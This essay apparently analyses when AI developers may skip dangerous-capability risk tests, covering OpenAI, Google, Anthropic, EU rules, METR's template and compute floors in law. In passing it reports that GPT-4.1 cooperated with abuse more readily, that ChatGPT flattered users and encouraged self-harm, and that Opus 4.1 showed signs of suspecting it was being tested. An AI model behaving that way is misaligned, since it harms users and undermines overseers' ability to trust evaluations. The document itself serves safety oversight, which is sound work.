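# When a model seems too weak to need a risk test

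## What an exemption from a risk test is

Companies that build large AI models test some of them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. A risk test is a thorough evaluation of this kind. It takes time and scarce expertise, so developers do not run it on every model. An exemption rule lets a developer skip the test when evidence that is easier to gather suggests the model is too weak to have these abilities. Company policies contain such rules, and laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation have much the same effect.

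OpenAI gave a reason of this kind when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major release. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would get no separate report, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, explained that GPT-4.1 was described this way because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat it on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

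Kahn and Nolan also stated the objection that GPT-4.1 might have passed the level of risk at which OpenAI would judge a model unsafe to release, and that no outsider could tell without a report. OpenAI was advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below that level. OpenAI also said on its launch page that the GPT-4.1 models had improved considerably at an important skill, powering agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The comparison with o3 could answer the objection only if o3 had passed its own tests, and OpenAI published o3's safety report two days after it released GPT-4.1.

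OpenAI replied in a new version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued the day after it released GPT-4.1. The framework said that even OpenAI's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a weaker model could not pose them either. In May, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, added that GPT-4.1 performed on a par with GPT-4o in standard safety evaluations and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*. OpenAI openly declined to publish, but neither statement settles whether it skipped the risk test or ran some of it and kept the results private.

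### What the full test involves

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each type of harm, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its policy requires extra safeguards. A model reaches the lower of OpenAI's two biology thresholds if it can give a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. Most large developers set such thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research were the most common concerns.

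To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers usually begin with question sets such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Software can mark most of the answers. Comparing models on mostly automated benchmarks takes days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

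Agent tasks require more of the model. It receives tools and a goal, and testers watch how far it gets. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the expense, although its task was harmless. It describes an agent that developed an app and submitted it to Apple for review. The run cost about $1,000 over ten days, of which only $25 went on development and submission. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review, and people had to step in five times. Testers also need to know how hard a task is for a person, which means paying people to do it. The tasks behind METR's best-known measure mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that better models now need longer tasks.

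In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or a security researcher plays the attacker, tries to get dangerous help from the model, and judges whether that help would work. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated tests, manual tests and expert review of a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks in total, or longer if something worrying turns up.

The human uplift trial takes far more work. Researchers give the model to one group of people but not to another, and compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 128 participants who attended at least 35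 sessions spent about 18,000 hours in the laboratory between them. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

Even this trial gave no clear answer. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had to pool the tasks afterwards to estimate an effect. They estimated a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62. Participants could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, which is too slow for a company that wants to release a model next week. Trials done entirely on computers are easier to arrange but still slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*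 (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 others with scientific training took on the coding and agent tasks. The Frontier Model Forum calls such simulations "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically, then applying the result to representative models.

All these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, because the prompt was clumsy, or because it lacked a tool that any serious attacker would supply. OpenAI therefore commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The framework also provides for fine-tuning the model, or training it further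 on a smaller set of data, if OpenAI plans to release its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then modify. OpenAI treats the resulting score as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world. METR found commitments to elicitation in seven of the twelve policies.

Developers ration risk testing mainly because models arrive faster than testers can examine them. When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that evaluations had to keep up. Competition shortens the schedule further. The Financial Times reported that safety testers had six months with GPT-4 but days with o3, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI disputed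 that it had reduced testing, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices "continue to be really rigorous". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often receive limited access and little time.

### Screen first, full test second

The usual way to save effort is to test in two stages. The developer first runs a screen, a quick check of the model's size, benchmark scores or performance on a short probe, and uses the result to decide whether to run the full risk test.

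OpenAI's framework, for example, covers a release only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed, so some models are excluded before any dangerous-capability test. Every covered model takes a suite of automated "Scalable Evaluations", each with a score level, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. If the scores are below those levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "Deep Dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

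A screen can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is flagging a model that lacks the dangerous capability, and a miss, or false negative, is failing to flag a model that has it.

| | The screen flags the model | The screen excuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model lacks the capability** | False alarm: the full test finds nothing, at a cost of days or weeks | Correct exemption: no further test |
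| **The model has the capability** | Correct flag: the full test can find it | Miss: no further test |

After a flag, the developer runs the full test and has a fair chance of learning whether the model poses the risk. After an exemption, it learns nothing, because it skips the test whether or not the model poses the risk. A company that has exempted twenty models without incident cannot tell whether all twenty exemptions were correct or one was a mistake. It may find out later, if outsiders test the model or someone misuses it, but by then the model is in use.

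A developer pays for an unnecessary test after every false alarm but sees nothing after a miss, so if it adjusts its screen based on experience, it will tend to loosen it. Developers can counter this by occasionally running the full test on models that the screen would have excused. OpenAI's framework partly does this, as it includes periodic deep dives to validate the automated evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may choose to test too many models, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

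How often a screen misses depends on the evidence it uses, and developers draw on four kinds of evidence that a model is weak. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model, is known before any testing begins. General benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, measure broad ability. Short probes test the dangerous skill directly; a developer might run part of a biology benchmark and complete it only if the early scores come close to a level of concern. Finally, a developer can compare the model with one it has already tested, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4.1 with o3.

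Compute and general benchmark scores are evidence about danger only if models that are weak overall are also weak at the dangerous task. A small model trained mainly on biological sequence data could be poor at everything else and still worth testing, and the Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for such specialised models. Probes test the dangerous task directly, so they don't depend on this assumption, but they can underestimate a model's ability if the elicitation is poor. A comparison with a model that has already been tested will miss whatever the earlier test missed.

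### Harms that weakness does not prevent

Everything so far concerns harms that require high capability. To help a novice make a pathogen, a model has to supply correct information that the novice could not readily find. To attack a well-defended network on its own, it has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. OpenAI's framework reflects this by tracking a capability most closely only if, among other things, the harm would be "net new", meaning out of reach with the tools available before recent AI. A model that is too weak cannot cause such harm, even if it attempts to.

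Other harms need very little ability. A model that encourages a distressed user to self-harm only needs to be fluent and agreeable. A small model that ranks job applications can be biased, and one with access to customer records can leak them. In spring 2025, ChatGPT encouraged grand delusions and self-harm in some users. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that this happened partly because OpenAI had not run the right tests, and so did not know that the model was flattering people against the company's intentions. OpenAI has since widened the baseline checks in its safety review before release, and its GPT-5.1 report lists evaluations for signs of psychosis or mania in users and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

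A weaker model can easily do worse than a stronger one on tests of conduct, as GPT-4.1 did. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells red-teaming and so has an interest in alarming results, but OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests of their public models, published in August 2025, pointed in a similar direction. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were more often willing to cooperate with abuse, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI had offered o3's greater capability as grounds for reassurance about GPT-4.1, but it gave no reassurance about GPT-4.1's willingness to cooperate with abuse.

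Developers disagree about whether their risk frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and prefers to handle manipulation largely by monitoring models after release. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation. But there is no serious case for exempting a weak model from tests for self-harm, bias or leaked data. Low capability can justify an exemption only from tests for harms that require high capability, and there are three competing positions on when it should.

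The most permissive position lets a developer skip the risk test for a model if a stronger one, the reference model, has already taken it and stayed below the capability thresholds. Others would set a fixed floor, in training compute or benchmark scores, and exempt every model below it. The strictest requires a developer to run the test unless it can document an inability argument, which is a case that the model cannot do something the harm requires, even when testers try hard to make it do so.

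## The case for skipping a model when a stronger one has been tested

OpenAI defended its treatment of GPT-4.1 by pointing to o3, but it did not spell the argument out. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reference model lacks the dangerous capability.
2. The new model is no stronger than the reference model in that domain.
3. The new model's safeguards are no weaker, and users get no wider access to it.
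4. Therefore the new model is acceptable, and the developer need not run a risk test on it.

The reasoning is hard to fault if the premises are true. If a model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, a model that is no better at biology cannot do so either. The argument needs the premise about access because a test result holds only under the conditions of the test. A company might test its large model as a service on its own computers, then publish the weights of a small one, which anyone could fine-tune. Although weaker at release, the small model could be stronger than the large one a month later.

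Google used almost exactly this argument in December 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Flash, a model based on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that Google had tested a preview of Pro and found that it reached none of the "critical capability levels", the capability thresholds in Google's safety framework. Because Flash was less capable than Pro, Google relied on Pro's results and judged Flash acceptable to release. It also distributed the two models in similar ways, which partly meets the premise about access.

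The weakest part of the case is the claim that Flash was "less capable". Google DeepMind compared the models on general abilities: reasoning, handling images and other media, tool use, languages and long documents. It gave no scores for Flash on tests of biological or cyberattack skill. It also didn't state on the card how far Pro had fallen short of the critical levels, although it published a separate report on Pro. If Pro fell far short, Flash could be somewhat better than Pro at biology and still be harmless, but if Pro only just fell short, a small error in the comparison would be enough to make the exemption wrong. Flash was also a strong model, significantly outperforming Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model earlier that year.

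### When the reference model passed because of its safeguards

A developer may approve a strong model because the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or because the developer is satisfied that refusals, filters and monitoring will stop people from using an ability the model has or might have. If safeguards were the reason, we can't assume that the strong model lacks the capability, so the fact that a new model is weaker is very little evidence that the new model lacks it.

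Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some biology test. If the reference model scored 50, a new model that does no better is also below 60. But if the reference model scored 80 and the developer released it behind safeguards, a weaker new model might score 70, and nobody would know it was above the threshold without testing it.

The developer can still base its argument on safeguards, but then it has to show that they work on the new model. A filter that screens every conversation should work much the same for any model. But refusal training changes a particular model, and it can turn out better or worse each time. GPT-4.1 was more likely than o3 to cooperate with abuse, though the same company released both in the same week.

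Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4 released in August 2025, needed both kinds of argument. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company had released Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. In biology, ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. Anthropic's approval of Opus 4 did not rest on the model being unable to give such help, so it could not show that Opus 4.1 was unable to either. Anthropic gave the new model the same protections and tested its refusals again. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4.

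The comparison worked better at the next level up, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic judged both models to be below that level, so it could argue that they were unable to give such help.

As models improve, fewer of them can be used to show that a weaker model lacks a dangerous ability. In April 2025, OpenAI could still argue that all its models were safe because they lacked such abilities. But in September 2026 it concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore cannot skip cyber tests on a weaker relative of Astra by arguing that Astra was harmless. It would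 have to compare the weaker relative with an older model that stayed below the threshold, and the relative may well be stronger than that older model.

Developers can still use comparisons to decide which models need precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. Overestimating a model under this rule wastes some computing power on monitoring, whereas a developer that underestimates a model when deciding whether to test it may release a dangerous one.

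### How Google decides whether to test again

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) includes a procedure for making the comparison. Google runs the full test, which it calls a "critical capability assessment", before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The assessment measures the model against the critical levels and against "tracked capability levels", a lower set added in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe.

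Google first screens later versions of the model with a "material capability change assessment". It runs this on various checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, after a round of post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. The assessment compares the checkpoint with the last one that was given the full test. Google considers factors such as what the model was built from, its size, the kinds of data it handles (text, images, sound and so on) and its scores on general benchmarks.

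Google then requires another full assessment only if two conditions both hold:

- the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better; and
- Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

A version can therefore be clearly stronger than its predecessor and still skip the full test, if Google thinks it is still far enough from danger. To help decide, Google may run light versions of its "early warning evaluations", the main tests in the full assessment. These light tests are optional, so Google can excuse a version based on the model it was developed from and its general scores, without directly testing the dangerous skill. Google also leaves the meaning of "material" to judgment and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

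The framework has a safety margin for models that improve between full tests. For each critical level, Google sets an "alert threshold", designed to flag models that might reach that level before the next full test. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually involving stronger safeguards. If Google finds the model is still far off, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. It may also test more often if models are improving fast enough to use up the margin.

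This arrangement suits a series of updates better than a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released under an earlier version of the framework. Under version 3.1, which covers models behind the frontier in one sentence, Google may apply the same screen to them to find out whether they need a full assessment.

### Anthropic's old trigger and its new one

Anthropic used to put numbers on the comparison. From October 2024 its policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Anthropic applied this standard to Opus 4.1, and a model could meet it in two ways:

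- It did notably better on automated tests in risky domains, which Anthropic defined as an increase of at least four times in effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute treats better methods as though they were extra computing power. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms gives a ninefold increase in effective compute. The six-month limit applied to existing models as well as new ones, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it.

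Opus 4.1 came out about three months after Opus 4, and Anthropic found that it met neither criterion. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for such a model. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but no human uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and government partners did not test the model again before its release. Anthropic called the automated tests voluntary, which slightly overstates how optional they were, because without at least some of them it would have had trouble showing that the model fell short of a standard defined partly by automated tests.

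The results were close. On a set of questions about novel biological engineering, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Opus 4.1 did slightly better on one long virology task (0.86 against 0.84) and worse on another (0.67 against 0.72). It solved 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, two more than Opus 4.

The choice of reference model matters because small gains can add up across releases. On 42 hard software problems, the average number solved rose from 16.6 to 18.4, and Anthropic had set its threshold at half, or 21. Two more updates with gains of that size would cross the threshold, but a developer that compared each model only with the previous release might see just small steps and never run the full test. Anthropic avoided this by comparing each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, and Google's framework has the same protection.

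Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, uses the phrase "significantly more capable", which is easy to confuse with the old wording but governs what Anthropic publishes, not whether it runs tests. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and "high-stakes misalignment", such as sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish once it determines that a model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed.

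A publicly deployed model that falls short of the trigger gets no such analysis at release, but Anthropic's Risk Reports still cover it. These reports come out every three to six months and document evaluations and other evidence for each of the company's publicly deployed models. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together "to avoid redundancy", and has to justify the grouping. It now largely decides for itself how many new tests a near-copy should take before release.

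It is hard to say whether the new policy is stricter or looser than the old one. Outsiders no longer have two fixed criteria to hold Anthropic to when it excuses a model from further testing. But Anthropic must now account publicly for weak models as well as strong ones, whereas the old policy let it stop at "no further testing".

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, has the most detailed version of the comparison. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter lightens some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". Developers have to make the case separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

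The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Normally this is a model that has been through the full risk assessment, been found to pose acceptable risks, and been covered in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The European Commission assumes this when the model is the developer's own. Finally, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the risks are unacceptable.

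There is a large exception for models that were on the market before the chapter was published, which do not need to have had the full assessment. GPT-4.1 would satisfy this part of the definition, even though OpenAI had released it three months earlier without a safety report. For these older models, the premise that the reference model is safe may rest on little more than a lack of reported problems.

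Nor does the reference model have to lack the dangerous capability. Its risks have to be acceptable, and safeguards can make them so. The European Commission therefore includes safeguards among the conditions that the new model has to meet:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, give or take a negligible error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific dangerous ability. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
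- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The benchmark condition is stricter than Google's rule in one important way, because it requires a direct measurement of the dangerous skill.

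A developer that relies on the clause must still evaluate the model and send the AI Office a report justifying both the choice of reference model and the claim that the new one is similar. Under the recitals, developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, but they may do less than the state of the art only where that can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The requirements that the European Commission lifts mostly concern outside scrutiny. The developer need not have independent evaluators test the model, or give them free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also need not publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer need not send the AI Office the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

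It is odd to lift these duties, because independent evaluators with access to a version without safeguards would be much more likely than the developer to find a missed risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The clause does not require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime.

The chapter also makes a quite different kind of comparison, under which a developer need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The European Commission need not assume that either model is harmless, because a thief could simply download the better one.

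### OpenAI's clause on updates and distilled models

OpenAI builds the comparison into the scope of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing its weights less precisely) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model did not cross a High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two levels. The exception is when there is reason to believe that the new model's capability has increased significantly.

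The footnote requires the parent model to have been below the threshold, which is essential to the argument. OpenAI's approval of the parent is not enough. Safeguards and access are covered separately. If OpenAI starts to let customers fine-tune a model, or releases its weights, the model comes back into scope whenever the old reports on its capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. All three premises of the comparison argument therefore appear in some form.

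The word "unexpectedly" makes the clause hard to apply. OpenAI has to measure an update's gain to know whether it was larger than expected, and the clause does not specify how. The wording also leaves out a large gain that everyone at the company had predicted, though the framework's general "plausible chance" rule should cover it. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI later confirmed in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework depends on compute thresholds set in law, so a model might fall under one framework but not the other.

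### Why defenders would test only the strongest model

The main reason to accept comparisons is that testers have limited time, and testing the strongest model is the most informative way to use it. If testers find that the strongest model can't cause the harm, they can apply that result to every model that is no better in that domain, whereas the same result for a weak model wouldn't tell them whether a stronger one could cause it. A company that can run only one uplift trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' 18,000 laboratory hours would be foolish to run it on the weaker model.

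Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after three months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods, so it doubled the interval to six months. This is a company's own account of why it loosened its rule, which is a reason for caution, but it is plausible. A hurried test is likely to involve poor elicitation, and a developer may miss more by testing every model badly than by testing a single model well.

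Defenders can also point out that testing a near-duplicate yields little new information. For example, besides the capability tests, Anthropic ran 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Many were about extreme situations, such as an attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 behaved very similarly, and the clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often. But the tests also showed slightly more signs that Opus 4.1 suspected it was being tested, which concerned Anthropic because it might make the results less valid.

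This is fair evidence that the two models were alike, but it comes from automated tests. Nobody ran the more expensive tests with experts and novices on Opus 4.1, so nobody knows whether those would have found a difference that the automated tests missed. The evidence also covers only one pair of models, released a few months apart by the same developer. Gemini 3 Flash was a separate model in the same series as Pro, so the case for treating it as a near-duplicate is weaker.

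The larger worry is that many exemptions depend on one test result. If a better scaffold later shows that the reference model had the dangerous capability, every exemption based on its inability loses its justification at once. OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve, but of the rules described here, only the EU's sets a deadline for revisiting the exempted models.

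The defenders' case depends heavily on how well the developer tests the reference model. It is strong if the developer uses the time saved to test that model harder, with more expert attackers and better tools, but none of these rules requires this.

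## The case for skipping models below a fixed floor

A company can use a comparison to exempt a new model from risk testing only if it has a tested model to compare it with. Many small developers behind the frontier have never run a full risk test, and they rarely know enough about a competitor's model to rely on its test results. A fixed floor, defined in advance by benchmark scores or training compute, suits them better.

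### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

The fullest example is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks for a company to fill in. METR offers it as an illustration and not as a recommendation, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A developer that adopts the template treats a model as safe to build and release, as far as catastrophic risk goes, if three conditions all hold:

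- The model scores below a general floor on every one of a set of benchmarks for question answering, mathematics, programming and so on. METR's example puts this floor conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
- The model also scores below a set of "pre-hazard" floors on cheap benchmarks for the dangerous skills, which are weapons-related biology, cyberattack and AI research. These floors lie well below the scores of human experts and of the frontier models of early 2024.
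- The developer has not trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If any of these conditions fails, the developer must move to full testing. It must then look for tasks that the dangerous ability requires and that the model is "robustly" unable to do, even when the developer makes a serious effort to help it succeed. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested.

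METR's template leaves the floors blank but lists reference scores to help a company choose them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8%. On ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that asks about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a company following the template would set its biology floor well under 57%. The cyber floor is harder to set because the better of the two scores listed for the suggested benchmark, which tests finding software flaws, is only 14.1%. If the floor were far below that, an exempt model could score only slightly higher than one that can hardly do the task at all.

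The template requires a direct measurement of each dangerous skill, which is more evidence than Google published when it excused Gemini 3 Flash. METR concedes that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky abilities, so it sets the floors low. An exempt developer must still publish its scores with each release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months about those scores and about when its models might cross a floor.

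### Compute floors in law

Legislators have mostly based their floors on training compute instead of benchmark scores. The European Union's floor is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer of a model below the floor must still do some paperwork, but normally doesn't have to run a risk test. The "similarly safe or safer" clause gives relief only to models already classed as posing systemic risk, usually because they are above this floor.

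Regulators can make exceptions for models above or below the floor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the floor must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the floor as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

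Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains which threshold the Commission's guidelines apply when the company cannot know or estimate that amount. It is a third of 10^25 operations for original models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for those that do not. The Commission set the bar high so that most fine-tuning would fall below it. A company could use 3 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that took 10^25 to train and still not take on a provider's duties. The modification alone would use thirty times the compute that the Commission treats as indicating a general-purpose model.

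California's floor is ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The law requires a developer above the floor to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and to summarize the results when it releases a new frontier model, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. These duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company with less revenue and an equally large model need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. The revenue threshold protects small businesses but is unrelated to whether a model is dangerous.

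New York uses the same two numbers in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the compute floor at 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning as California does. The amendment also replaced a definition of large developers that depended on compute with the revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

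All three laws leave out the specialised models that need full testing under METR's template. The American statutes cover only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the EU's rule covers only general-purpose models. None of them covers a model trained only on genetic sequences, however much compute went into it.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers have no published threshold for checking whether their next model is covered.

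### Why defenders like a fixed number

A floor takes very little work to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute it has used without running any test, and running a few automated benchmarks takes days at most. The developer can also plan around a compute floor before training starts, because it chooses how much compute to buy.

A number is also harder to dispute than a judgment. Google tests an updated model again only if the improvement is "material", and OpenAI's clause on updates depends on whether a gain was "unexpectedly" large. A team that is eager to release a model can interpret either word to suit itself, but it would find it much harder to dispute that 2 × 10^26 is above a floor of 10^26. The California Legislature evidently values these qualities. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before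 training that the law will apply to them, how easily that can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Requiring risk tests for every model would also burden small developers. A start-up with a dozen employees could not run an uplift trial like that of Hong and colleagues, and legally requiring it to try would either drive the company out of the field or produce a bad test. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

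Another argument for a floor set at the level of early-2024 models is that anyone can now download models much better than GPT-4o. If a start-up releases a general model weaker than GPT-4o, a would-be attacker gains almost nothing, whether or not the model would have passed a risk test. I find this the most persuasive reason for a floor like METR's, though it depends on the floor staying where it is.

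### How long the safety margin lasts

The main objection is that a fixed floor becomes outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a few years after the floor is set, new models below it may be dangerous even if earlier ones were safe.

The rate is easy to work out. Suppose that a dangerous ability currently takes an amount of compute D, and that legislators set the floor at D/m, so that m is the safety margin. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years the ability takes only D/k^t. The margin runs out when k^t equals m, which gives

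t = ln(m) / ln(k)

With a tenfold margin and a threefold fall each year, the floor is good for about 2.1 years.

A recent estimate of falling costs implies that the margin would last a much shorter time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If k were 13, a tenfold margin would last about eleven months. But Epoch AI's figure is the price of running models, not training them, and cheaper chips also lower that price, so it probably overstates k. At k = 5, the margin would last about 17 months.

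Legislators can't easily fix this by starting with a bigger margin, because the floor's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of m. Raising the margin from 10 to 100 only doubles the lifetime. If k were 13, a floor that had to last two years would need to start 169 times below the danger level, which would subject many harmless models to testing.

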